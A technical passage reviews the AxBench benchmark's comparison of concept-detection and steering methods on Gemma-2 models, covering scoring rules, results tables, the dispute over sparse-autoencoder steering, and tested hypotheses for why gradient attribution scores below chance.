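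AxBench trains SSV by adding exactly $w$ but tests it by adding $\alpha w$, which can be a very different size. Wu and colleagues don't fix the length of $w$ at 1, because they found that this made it hard to steer with. If its highest detection score were 50, even a factor of 0.2 would add $10w$, ten times what was added in training. The paper includes an SSV response at a factor of 0.2 that is already gibberish. This is consistent with overshooting, but one response isn't enough to establish it.

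Later work deals with the factor during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues draw a random factor at each training step so that the vector works at several strengths. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the factor together with the direction, which removes the search afterwards. The paper's analysis shows that if the factor's learning rate is higher, the direction's must be proportionally lower, or the product of factor and direction becomes unstable. The learning rates and starting sizes still need tuning, but only once for each layer of a model rather than for every concept.

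### ReFT-r1

ReFT-r1 (short for rank-1 representation finetuning), which uses one direction for both tasks, gives each token the score

$$a_i=\text{ReLU}(h_i\cdot w),$$

and the same scores decide how hard to push during training. If $\bar a$ is the mean of the $k$ highest scores in the passage, the method adds $\bar a\,w$ to every hidden representation and minimises

$$-\sum_t\log P\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x;\ h_i\leftarrow h_i+\bar a\,w\big)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i\,\notin\,\text{top }k}a_i .$$

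Suppose a passage has four tokens with scores of 0, 0.5, 4 and 6, and $k=2$. Then $\bar a=5$, so all four tokens receive a push of $5w$, and the penalty is $0.5\lambda$.

Wu and colleagues describe the method as a combination of probing and steering, but the formula contains no classification loss. Instead, $w$ learns to detect the concept through $\bar a$. On a passage about the bridge, a push towards the bridge makes the text more likely, and the push can be strong only if some tokens score highly. The penalty keeps the other tokens' scores low, so $w$ has to respond to a few tokens rather than the whole passage. If training also includes negative passages, a push towards the bridge makes their text less likely, which discourages high scores on those passages.

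In training, $\bar a$ is computed from the complete passage, so the steering applied to an early token depends on later tokens. Those later tokens don't exist yet when the model is generating text, so at test time Wu and colleagues steer with ReFT-r1 as they do with DiffMean, using a fixed $\alpha$ based on the highest detection score. *HyperSteer* (2025), a later study that compares against ReFT-r1, instead describes the test-time strength as a mean of the top $k$ scores, computed on the evaluation set.

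### How AxBench scores steering

For each concept, Wu and colleagues draw 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public collection of ordinary user requests. The steered model answers each one at 14 different factors, in up to 128 tokens. GPT-4o-mini then judges every answer three times, with a separate prompt for each question:

- Concept: is the concept clearly present, regardless of grammar or sense?
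- Instruction: is the text related in topic to the instruction?
- Fluency: does the text read naturally, regardless of what it is about?

The judge writes a short explanation before giving each rating of 0, 1 or 2. A single prompt for all the ratings had worked badly, because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept when the answer followed the instruction. The instruction rating measures only whether the answer is on topic, so a factually wrong answer can still receive a 2.

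The score of an answer is the *harmonic mean* of its ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1i+\frac1f},\qquad S=0\ \text{ if any rating is 0.}$$

In one published example, the concept was "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" and the instruction was to explain natural selection. ReFT-r1 at a factor of 0.2 produced an explanation that compared natural selection to a playground. The judge gave it 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the ordinary average is 1 but the harmonic mean is 0. The harmonic mean suits this purpose because an ordinary average would give a good score to a model that ignores the steering and answers normally. An answer from an SAE feature received 1, 1 and 2, for a harmonic mean of $3/(1+1+0.5)=1.2$.

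At a factor of 1.2, the text generated with ReFT-r1 was about picnics, music and laughter and never got to natural selection, yet its published ratings are also 0, 2 and 1. This is probably a copying mistake, since the text clearly has the concept and lacks the topic.

With three ratings of this kind, an answer can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method's average score therefore depends heavily on how many of its answers score 0. An average of 0.5 means at least half of the answers scored 0.

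The result also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers. Two answers rated (0, 2, 2) and (2, 0, 2) each score 0, so their average is 0. Averaging the ratings first would give (1, 1, 2) and a harmonic mean of 1.2, although neither answer did what was asked. AxBench defines the score for each answer separately, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which borrows the scoring scheme, also combines the ratings within each example.

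Wu and colleagues choose the factor separately for each method and concept. They pick the one with the highest average score on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five. As in the tuning of the classification heads, choosing the highest score favors lucky results, and the split keeps that luck from inflating the reported score. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.7, an average of five has a standard deviation of about 0.31. The best of 14 equally good factors would then look about 0.5 better than it is, if the factors' errors were independent. Testing on new instructions removes this inflation, but the choice is still noisy, so some concepts will end up with a poor factor.

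*From Stories to Features* (2026) uses the same 0-to-2 ratings but reports the scores at every strength instead of choosing one. These scores also show the concept becoming stronger while fluency and relevance decline. Reporting every strength takes more space, but it shows whether a method works over a wide range or only at one carefully chosen strength.

### The settings, and what the tuning favoured

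DiffMean has only the steering factor to choose. For the methods that need training, Wu and colleagues searched for settings on the same ten concepts as they did for the classification heads, and chose these:

| Setting | Probe, 2B | Probe, 9B | ReFT-r1, 2B | ReFT-r1, 9B | SSV, both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 48 | 48 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Learning rate | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
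| Epochs | 24 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The probe for the 2B model also had a weight decay of 0.001, chosen from four values between 0.0001 and 0.1. Its batch size, learning rate and number of epochs were all the largest in the search, so a wider search might have found a better probe. ReFT-r1 and SSV used the fewest epochs in the search and might have done better with even fewer.

Wu and colleagues chose all these settings by detection AUC alone, even for methods they also tested on steering. They cite limited computing power, and choosing settings by steering performance would indeed have required a lot of it. Testing how well one setting steers on ten concepts takes 1,400 answers and 4,200 ratings, and the probe's grid for the 2B model has 192 combinations.

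This rule can hurt a method's steering score. In the two-entry example, the setting with the best AUROC would cancel travel writing most completely, and steering with its direction would change the travel writing most. This problem can affect the probe, SSV and ReFT-r1, but not DiffMean, which has no training settings. A poor steering score for the probe therefore comes from a probe that Wu and colleagues did not tune for steering, though better settings would not necessarily close a large gap.

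### What each method needs at run time

| Method | Work for one concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean, linear probe | Forward pass up to the chosen layer, then one dot product per token | Score for each token |
| ReFT-r1 or SSV as detector | The same, with negative scores set to 0 | Score for each token |
| I×G | Full forward pass, then one backward pass to the chosen layer | Score for each token |
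| IG, 50 steps | 50 forward and 50 backward passes through the layers above | Score for each token |
| Steering | Generation of a new answer, with a vector added at each token | Text that someone must read or rate |

Steering adds almost no computation to text generation. For detection, the difference in computation between the methods grows with the number of concepts. A dot product in Gemma-2-2B takes 2,304 multiplications per token, and all concepts at one layer can share the same forward pass. Checking a passage for 500 concepts therefore takes one partial forward pass and 500 dot products per token. I×G takes 500 backward passes, one from each concept's head, and IG with 50 steps takes 25,000.

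## Results of the direct comparison on 500 concepts

Gradient attribution takes far more computation per concept than a dot product, so it would have to detect concepts better than a probe to be worth using for that job. In AxBench it did much worse. Wu and colleagues report these mean AUROCs over the 500 concepts at each site:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
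|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.948 | 0.946 | 0.955 | 0.921 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.946 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.965 | 0.966 | 0.869 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.940 | 0.943 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.924 | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.907 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.931 | 0.904 | 0.912 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.934 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.854 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.742 | 0.809 | 0.572 | 0.725 |
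| SAE | 0.695 | 0.735 | 0.755 | 0.631 | 0.659 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.559 | 0.622 |
| IG | 0.426 | 0.440 | 0.375 | 0.508 | 0.383 |
| I×G | 0.246 | 0.243 | 0.217 | 0.193 | 0.330 |

For prompting, GPT-4o-mini rates the concept's presence in each passage from 0 to 2. The word-count method is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs, and it uses no language model. The SAE method uses the feature whose description supplied the concept, while SAE-A uses whichever feature best separates the labelled training passages. PCA takes the direction along which the hidden representations of positive passages vary most, and LAT does the same for differences between randomly paired representations.

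A paired t-test found no significant difference among DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 leads at three of the four sites, but its drop to 0.869 at the last one lowers its average.

Each site has its own list of concepts, so the columns are hard to compare. Word counts don't depend on the layer, yet their score rises from 0.909 to 0.931 between the two Gemma-2-2B columns. A difference of about 0.02 between columns can therefore come from the concepts alone.

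I×G ranks last at every site, and IG ranks second to last. A detector that guessed separately for each concept would average within about 0.01 of 0.5, so chance can't explain these scores. Reversing I×G's ranking would raise its average to 0.754, above the SAE's 0.695. The gradients therefore carry some information about the concept, but with the wrong sign.

### Why word counts do almost as well

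DiffMean scores a random positive passage below a random negative one in about 6 of 100 pairs, and word counts do so in about 9 of 100. Using the model's hidden representations, as DiffMean does, thus avoids only about a third of the errors. One reason is the choice of concepts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's descriptions lean towards concepts tied to particular tokens and miss more abstract ones. A passage about rental services will contain words like "lease" and "deposit" even if it contains none of the words in the description.

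The way Wu and colleagues built the passages also helps. For a concept about code, the positive passages answer programming tasks, while only about 15% of the instructions used to produce the ordinary negatives concern code. A detector that could only recognize code, but did so perfectly, would score about 0.925 against those negatives.

The two writers are a bigger problem. The earlier estimate that a detector of the writer alone would score 0.75 assumed that half of the negatives were hard, but the actual share is much smaller. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, counted 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and only 2 to 8 hard negatives per concept in a ten-concept version of the test. The totals for the 500 concepts fit the same pattern, with about four hard negatives each. A detector that recognized the writer perfectly would rank every positive above Gemma's 36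 ordinary negatives and do no better than chance on the four that GPT-4o-mini wrote:

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{36\times1+4\times0.5}{40}=0.95 .$$

That is higher than the average of any method in the table. Text from the two models may also be easy to tell apart. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to write plain text, while Gemma's sample answers in the paper are full of bold headings and bullet points, which a word count can pick up. Wu and colleagues note that the word-count method exploits statistical biases in generated text.

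A later result also suggests that a method can score well on this test by making only coarse distinctions. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, grouped Gemma-2-2B's layer-20 representations into regions without labels, then chose the region that best detected each concept in the training passages. With 5,796 regions, the average AUROC was 0.937. With only 226 regions it was still 0.889, although many of the 500 concepts then had to share a region. Some concepts are similar, such as several about error messages, but a region can't distinguish between the concepts that share it.

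The supervised methods may still be detecting the concept. The prompted judge scored 0.929 without seeing the training passages, so it couldn't have learned the writers' habits from them, and its score indicates that the concept is usually visible in the text. But AxBench's averages don't show how much a method relies on the concept and how much on the writers' habits. An AUROC against hard negatives alone could help separate the two, and four per concept would give about 2,000 at each site. Balasubramanian and Feizi did score hard negatives separately for their own method, a language-model agent that searches a database of hidden representations. It beat a model trained to answer questions about such representations by 0.10.

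The classification head could also have used the shortcut. The gradient methods therefore scored below chance on a test that one can nearly pass by counting words.

### When the concept is rare

AxBench's second detection test adds 3,600 negative passages, so only about 1% of the passages are positive. Wu and colleagues score it with *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the concept) and recall (the share of passages with the concept that the detector flags). They also compute F1 on the balanced passages for comparison.

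Suppose a detector flags 90% of the positives and 5% of the negatives. With 36 of each, it makes about 2 false alarms and has an F1 of 0.92. With 3,636 negatives, it makes about 182 false alarms and 32 correct detections, and its F1 falls to 0.26. A stricter cut-off that flags 60% of the positives and 0.2% of the negatives would raise the F1 to 0.67. The second test therefore mostly measures whether the highest scores belong to passages with the concept.

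A high score is much easier to get on the balanced test. Wu and colleagues choose the cut-off that maximizes F1, and flagging every passage gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive, compared with 0.02 when 1% are.

The ranking of the methods hardly changes between the two tests. SAEs do poorly on both, even though their features are rarely active, which might have limited false alarms. When the concept is rare, the scores of LAT and PCA fall much more than those of the leading methods.

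### Steering

The steering test compares the vectors with prompting and three fine-tuning methods. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, sometimes with examples. Full fine-tuning (SFT) updates every weight, LoRA trains small matrices added to the weights, and LoReFT trains small edits to hidden representations at several layers. Scores run from 0 to 2, and the last column gives the share of concepts on which a method beat the SAE, counting ties as half a win.

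| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Wins against SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 89.0% |
| SFT (20 concepts) | 0.676 | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | 88.8% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 81.8% |
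| DiffMean | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 50.0% |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 48.8% |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 45.8% |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 43.1% |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 43.0% |
| SSV | 0.026 | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 34.3% |

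Wu and colleagues report no steering scores for IG and I×G. They treat steering as not applicable because both methods score each token and don't produce a fixed direction to add to the model's activations. Later work, such as *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026), does use gradients to steer.

Prompting gained most from the larger model, presumably because Gemma-2-9B follows instructions better. ReFT-r1 and DiffMean steered better at the earlier of the two layers in each model. Stronger steering always made the answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers it eventually weakened the concept in the answers too, while at the later layers the concept mostly kept getting stronger.

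The table has no row for the unsteered model, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports unsteered scores of 0.164, 0.159 and 0.169 for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model on 50 AxBench concepts. An unsteered answer can score above zero because some concepts, such as statements about the nature and condition of entities, appear in ordinary answers. If these figures carry over to the 500 concepts, then on average SAE steering did not improve the score, DiffMean improved it slightly, and steering with the probe lowered it.

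### A good detector can be a poor steering vector

The probe detects concepts about as well as any method in AxBench, but it steers worse than every method except SSV. At layer 31 of the 9B model, it is the best detector that uses hidden representations, yet its steering score is 0.099. SAE-A shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

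Eight methods in the two tables take a direction from hidden representations and use it for both detection and steering. The rank correlation between their average detection and steering scores is 0.29, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation. With only eight methods, 0.29 is indistinguishable from no relation.

An imprecise direction also harms detection much less than steering. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict ReFT-r1's direction from the concept's description alone, then tested it on concepts it had not seen. On layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the predicted directions had an AUROC of 0.965, against 0.966 for directions trained on labelled passages, but a steering score of only 0.466, against 0.630. They also learned a linear map from the 2B model's directions to the 9B model's. The mapped directions detected concepts slightly better than those trained on the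 9B model (0.974) but steered worse (0.541).

As in the earlier travel-writing example, a direction can rank passages almost perfectly and still change unrelated properties of the text when used for steering.

### How far the scores generalize

AxBench labels whole passages, so it does not test whether a method finds the right token. A method could get a perfect AUROC by always giving its highest score to the full stop at the end of a passage, as long as that score was higher in passages with the concept. Another method could mark the right word in every passage with the concept and still get a low AUROC because it also gave high scores to irrelevant words elsewhere. Gradient attribution was designed to locate the relevant words, and the AUROC of 0.246 does not measure how well I×G does this.

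The experiment used only 5 IG steps on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 50 on Gemma-2-2B. This is a weakness, but it doesn't obviously explain the result, because IG averaged 0.446 on the 9B model and 0.408 on the 2B model. The concepts differ between the models, so more steps might still improve IG on the larger one.

A method can also score low because of its recipe rather than its underlying idea. SSV averaged 0.026 in AxBench, the lowest of any steering method. Wu, Yu and colleagues later trained steering vectors with the same objective at the same four sites, but varied the steering factor during training, added a bias term and searched for settings again. Their vectors scored 0.663, 0.568, 0.788 and 0.580, an average of 0.650. That is higher than ReFT-r1's 0.543, which weakens AxBench's suggestion that learning detection and steering jointly may be the key to progress. A different recipe might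 also improve the gradient methods, but the gains in steering aren't evidence that a better recipe exists for gradient detection.

All the detection results come from two Gemma-2 models released in 2024, and all the passages are synthetic. *RepBench* (2026) argues that most work on probing and steering relies on data created for each study, which makes results hard to compare and reproduce. It builds training sets from existing benchmarks and tests whether a direction learned on one dataset works on others. AxBench gives every method the same data but doesn't test them on text from another source, where a detector that had learned GPT-4o-mini's style would probably fail.

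### Later steering results

Wu and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for steering with a single vector. Its main additions since the original paper are HyperSteer, RePS and filtered SAE features.

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer | 0.917 | – | 0.742 | 1.091 | – |
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
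| RePS | 0.720 | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| SAE, filtered | 0.508 | – | – | 0.546 | 0.470 |

HyperSteer has scores for only two sites, where prompting averages 0.903, so its lead over prompting is smaller than the difference between their overall averages. HyperSteer also produces a new vector for each instruction, rather than using one fixed vector per concept. A second copy of Gemma computes this vector from the concept's description and the steered model's hidden representations of the user's instruction.

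The leaderboard scores are for concepts that HyperSteer was trained on. On new concepts, *HyperSteer* reports scores of 0.608 for the 2B model and 0.934 for the 9B model, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. HyperSteer's scores on new concepts are still higher than ReFT-r1's on concepts it was trained for. Reaching them took about 16,000 training concepts, and performance on new concepts rose roughly with the logarithm of that number.

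RePS, from Wu, Yu and colleagues, trains a steering vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely than the other when the vector is added to the hidden representations, and less likely when the vector's direction is removed from them. These vectors score higher than prompting at layer 10 of the 2B model but lower elsewhere. Prompting also scores higher on newer models, with 1.547 against 1.269 for RePS on Gemma-3-27B in a test with 100 concepts and longer answers.

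Prompting does worse when the user tries to override it. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether models could be kept from following 20 rules, such as including a telephone number, while the user tried to override the suppression in their message. On Gemma-3-27B, the steering vector scored 0.734 and the better of two prompts scored 0.275.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench's poor results for SAEs drew the most objections. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue that Wu and colleagues steered with the wrong features. People usually name a feature after the text that activates it, but the feature may have little effect on what the model writes. Arad and colleagues therefore turn up each feature while the model reads a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and check whether the words associated with the feature become more likely. They kept only the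 features that pass this test, which gave the filtered scores on the leaderboard. Those scores are two to three times as high as AxBench's SAE scores.

Filtering accounts for only part of that gain. When Arad and colleagues reran the SAE method without a filter, they got 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement came before filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge could have raised the scores. The sample is an unlikely cause, because changing it should move an average over 500 concepts with five instructions each by only 0.01 or 0.02.

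When the filter removes a feature, it also removes that feature's concept from the average. In a sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of features, and the best AxBench scores came from a stricter threshold of 0.1. The filtered average therefore covers the concepts easiest to steer with an SAE, while ReFT-r1's average covers all 500. A fair comparison would require scoring ReFT-r1 on the same concepts.

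Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the feature descriptions instead. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched each tag to the SAE feature whose activity predicted it best. On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these features scored close to the figure of about 0.6 that AxBench reports for LoRA. The method did nearly as well without the causal test from Arad and colleagues.

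The paper's subtitle says that SAEs can outperform simple methods, which is more than the experiment shows. Prompting still scored higher, and it did better on the new tags than on AxBench's concepts, so the tags are probably easier. The scores for LoRA and DiffMean come from the original 500 concepts, and neither was rerun on the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen also present their choice of a separate strength for each feature as a departure from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues did that too. The paper's approach failed on Llama-3.1-8B.

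Their strongest evidence is the rating for the concept alone. With AxBench's descriptions, prompting scored much higher than SAE steering on this rating, but with the new labels most of that gap closed. Easier concepts would help both methods, so the narrower gap suggests that many of the original descriptions were wrong about what the features do. SAE-A's detection score also supports this explanation, because most concepts had a feature that detected them well, but it often wasn't the one with the matching description. Wu and colleagues had themselves named poor descriptions as a partial cause.

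Jørgensen and Hansen also found errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It gave a concept score of 0 to an answer for the label "spain" that contained a code comment in Spanish, and to an answer for "training" that repeated the word "hypertrophy" about twenty times. In a small trial, Danish students rated some answers more generously than the judge did, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one steering method over another. Such errors make the absolute scores less reliable than the large gaps between methods.

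Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the gradient methods on these 500 concepts as of December 2026. The leaderboard covers only steering, and Rumbelow's comparison of detectors copies the scores of all twelve AxBench methods except SSV, IG and I×G. The scores of 0.426 and 0.246 therefore come from a single implementation.

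## Diagnosing attribution scores that fail

I×G's average AUROC of 0.246 becomes 0.754 when the sign of every score is reversed, so on AxBench's passages a small gradient was a moderately good indicator that the concept was present. Wu and colleagues don't explain why, so the causes proposed below are hypotheses, each with a test. Most of the tests need no new data because Wu and colleagues have released their code and passages.

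The reversed score is still a poor detector. Choosing the sign requires labels, but 36 passages of each kind are enough, because a detector that guessed at random would score 0.25 or lower less than once in a thousand attempts. But anyone with labels can train a probe, and AxBench's probes did far better than the reversed score's 0.754.

The average may also combine groups of concepts with very different scores. If I×G scored 0.10 on four fifths of the concepts and 0.83 on the rest, the average would also be 0.246. Reversing the scores for every concept would again give 0.754, but reversing only those for concepts below 0.5 would give 0.886. It therefore helps to start with a histogram of the 500 AUROCs. If nearly all of them are around 0.25, one cause probably affects every concept. If they are widely spread, it makes more sense to look at what the worst concepts have in common.

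### What the cause has to explain

Under the published formula, a sign error in the code can't be the cause. The score of a token is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's components. If a head gives the probability $p$ to "present", it gives $1-p$ to "absent", so the gradients of the two differ only in sign. Differentiating the wrong output would therefore leave every score unchanged. Wu and colleagues also rescale the passage scores for each concept to lie between 0 and 1, but this can't be the cause either because it preserves their order.

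Random error pulls an AUROC towards 0.5, so an AUROC below 0.5 must come from something that makes gradients systematically larger on negative passages than on positive ones.

### Gradient size measures sensitivity, not presence

For a linear head with raw score $w\cdot h$, the gradient is $w$ for every passage. Its size never varies, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Adding a sigmoid makes the sizes differ, but they then depend on how close the classifier's output is to 0.5. Here is the earlier classifier, $\text{sigmoid}(3a+b-1)$, on four passages.

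| Passage | $a$ | $b$ | Raw score | Probability | Gradient size in $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mention of the bridge | 2 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.996 | 0.012 |
| Faint mention | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.75 |
| No mention | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.71 |
| Strong evidence against | −2 | 0 | −7 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The clear mention scores about 60 times lower than the faint one, and also far lower than the passage with no mention. The last row shows that the gradient is also tiny when the classifier is very sure the bridge is absent. Saturation therefore pushes the AUROC below 0.5 only if the head is more confident on positive passages than on negative ones. That is plausible for AxBench, because the positives for one concept resemble each other while the negatives cover ordinary text, code and mathematics. But Wu and colleagues don't report the heads' probabilities, so readers can't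 tell from the paper whether it happened.

The last row is also a reason not to rely on the reversed score, which would rank the passage with strong evidence against the bridge above the one with a clear mention. A reversed detector that scored 0.754 on AxBench could therefore fail on a collection with easier negatives.

Dividing each passage's score by $p(1-p)$ tests whether the sigmoid caused the reversal. By the chain rule, this gives the score for the raw output without another backward pass. If the AUROC then rises to about 0.5, the sigmoid was the cause and the gradient's size carries no other information about the concept. If it stays near 0.25, something else caused the reversal. The published formula may already use the raw output, in which case the final sigmoid is not the cause.

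Saturation can also occur inside Gemma. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use gradients to estimate the effect of removing a component, and warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when gradients are small. Their example is softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. It saturates when a token gives nearly all its attention to one position, so small changes in the scores barely affect the weights. They suggest that IG might help. Gemma's normalization steps have an effect similar to saturation, because a fixed change to a long vector alters its direction less than the same change to a short one. If tokens that express a concept have longer vectors, they will tend to have smaller gradients.

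Comparing I×G with IG can reveal such problems, because IG also uses gradients from earlier on the path. Arora and colleagues used both methods to rank a model's components. The methods scored almost the same on four subject–verb agreement tasks, but on four arithmetic tasks I×G scored 0.14 each time and IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20. A gap like that means the gradient at the real input poorly represents the gradients along the rest of the path, whatever the reason.

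In AxBench, IG is closer to chance than I×G is at all four sites, as we would expect if saturation were part of the problem. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saturation, because AxBench's formula for I×G leaves out the multiplication by the input.

### Absolute values erase evidence against the concept

Taking absolute values of attribution scores can rank the wrong passage first. Suppose a classifier has the raw score $3a-4c$, where $a$ measures mentions of a bridge and $c$ measures talk of card games. In the passage about a walk over the Golden Gate Bridge, "Bridge" has $a=1$ and $c=0$, so it contributes 3. In the passage about an evening of bridge, the card game, "bridge" has $a=0.5$ and contributes 1.5, while "card" has $c=1$ and contributes −4. If we keep the signs and rank each passage by its highest token score, the Golden Gate passage correctly ranks first, with 3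 against 1.5. If we take absolute values, the card game passage ranks first, with 4 against 3.

The training set for AxBench's heads had no hard negatives, so little in it would have taught them about card games, but they could learn Gemma's writing habits from the ordinary negatives. If a head uses bullet points and bold headings as evidence that the concept is absent, those tokens should get large negative scores. Taking absolute values would make these some of the highest scores in the passage. Only the negative passages would contain many such tokens, so the AUROC could fall well below 0.5 even if the head classified every passage correctly.

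Summing absolute values can also hide a real contribution within a single token. A gradient in Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 entries. If each entry's contribution had size $s$ and a random sign, the signed sum would typically be about $\sqrt{2304}\,s=48s$, but the sum of absolute values would always be $2304s$. A real contribution of $100s$ would stand out in the first sum and be hard to notice in the second.

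We can test this hypothesis by replacing the sum of absolute values with the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector, then checking whether the AUROC rises. Listing the tokens with the most negative products would show whether formatting is involved. We can also compute a separate AUROC against the hard negatives, because GPT-4o-mini wrote both those and the positives. If the reversal disappears in that comparison, it probably comes from the writers' habits.

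### A raw embedding as the baseline for a deeper layer

AxBench's IG starts from the raw embedding of a space token even at layer 31, which never receives raw embeddings in normal use. The head might classify the concept as present in such an unusual input, in which case the input would not be a neutral starting point.

The baseline also affects the size of the scores through the factor $h_t-h'_t$. If the vectors at deeper layers are much longer than a raw embedding, this difference is close to $h_t$. After the software takes absolute values, tokens with long vectors get high scores almost regardless of the concept.

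IG does worse at the deeper layer in both models. I×G, which has no space-token baseline, also does worse there in the smaller model but does better in the larger one. This pattern fits the hypothesis, but two comparisons are weak evidence, and each site has its own concepts. A poor baseline can't explain I×G's score, so there must be at least one other cause.

To test whether the baseline is the problem, we can run the space tokens through the earlier layers before using them as the baseline, or use the average vector of the negative passages at the chosen layer instead. If either change alone raises the AUROC from below 0.5 to well above it, the original baseline caused the failure.

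### Length, position and pooling

The highest of many random numbers tends to be larger than the highest of a few, so maximum pooling favours long passages. Suppose the token scores are pure noise, drawn independently from the same distribution. If positive passages have $n_+$ tokens and negative ones $n_-$, then

$$\text{AUROC}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}.$$

Negatives 1.5 times as long as positives would give an AUROC of 0.40. An AUROC of 0.246 would require negatives about three times as long as positives. The training passages average about 119 tokens and nearly all of them are positives, so the negatives would have to average around 365 tokens. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain I×G's low score, though it could account for much of IG's smaller deficit.

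Mean pooling can have the opposite effect. In a long passage, the last token's attention is spread over more positions, so most tokens have less influence on the head and the mean is lower. Because the paper is inconsistent about pooling, the direction of any length effect is uncertain. To test for one, we can compute both scores, check how each correlates with length, and repeat the comparison on passages cut to the same number of tokens.

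Position may matter more than length. If the last token's direct link to the head gives it the largest gradient in nearly every passage, maximum pooling discards the other tokens. Positive and negative passages may also end differently. One sample answer in the paper, apparently by Gemma, breaks off mid-list, while a complete answer would normally end with a full stop. If many negatives break off, a head that takes in only the last token could learn to recognize unfinished text. We can check by recording which position has the largest gradient in each passage and scoring the passages again without the first and last few tokens.

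### Word and position bias when there is nothing to find

A detector must also score negative passages, which don't mention the concept and so give the attribution method nothing relevant to highlight. In these passages, maximum pooling picks whichever token the method tends to score highly. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured such tendencies in *Explanation Bias is a Product* by training classifiers on data with no pattern to learn.

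Kamp and colleagues generated three datasets of 20-token sequences and assigned labels at random. One dataset mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and the third arranged 20 different punctuation marks in random order. Each dataset had 8,000 sequences for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They trained BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

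An unbiased attribution method should give its highest score to each position equally often, and to each word or punctuation mark as often as it occurs. The table shows how far six methods depart from this, averaged over the three datasets. The *Jensen–Shannon distance* measures the departure, using the top-scoring token from every test sequence. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

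| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Word, BERT | Word, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| I×G | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| IG, not multiplied by input | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| IG, multiplied by input | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| LIME | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

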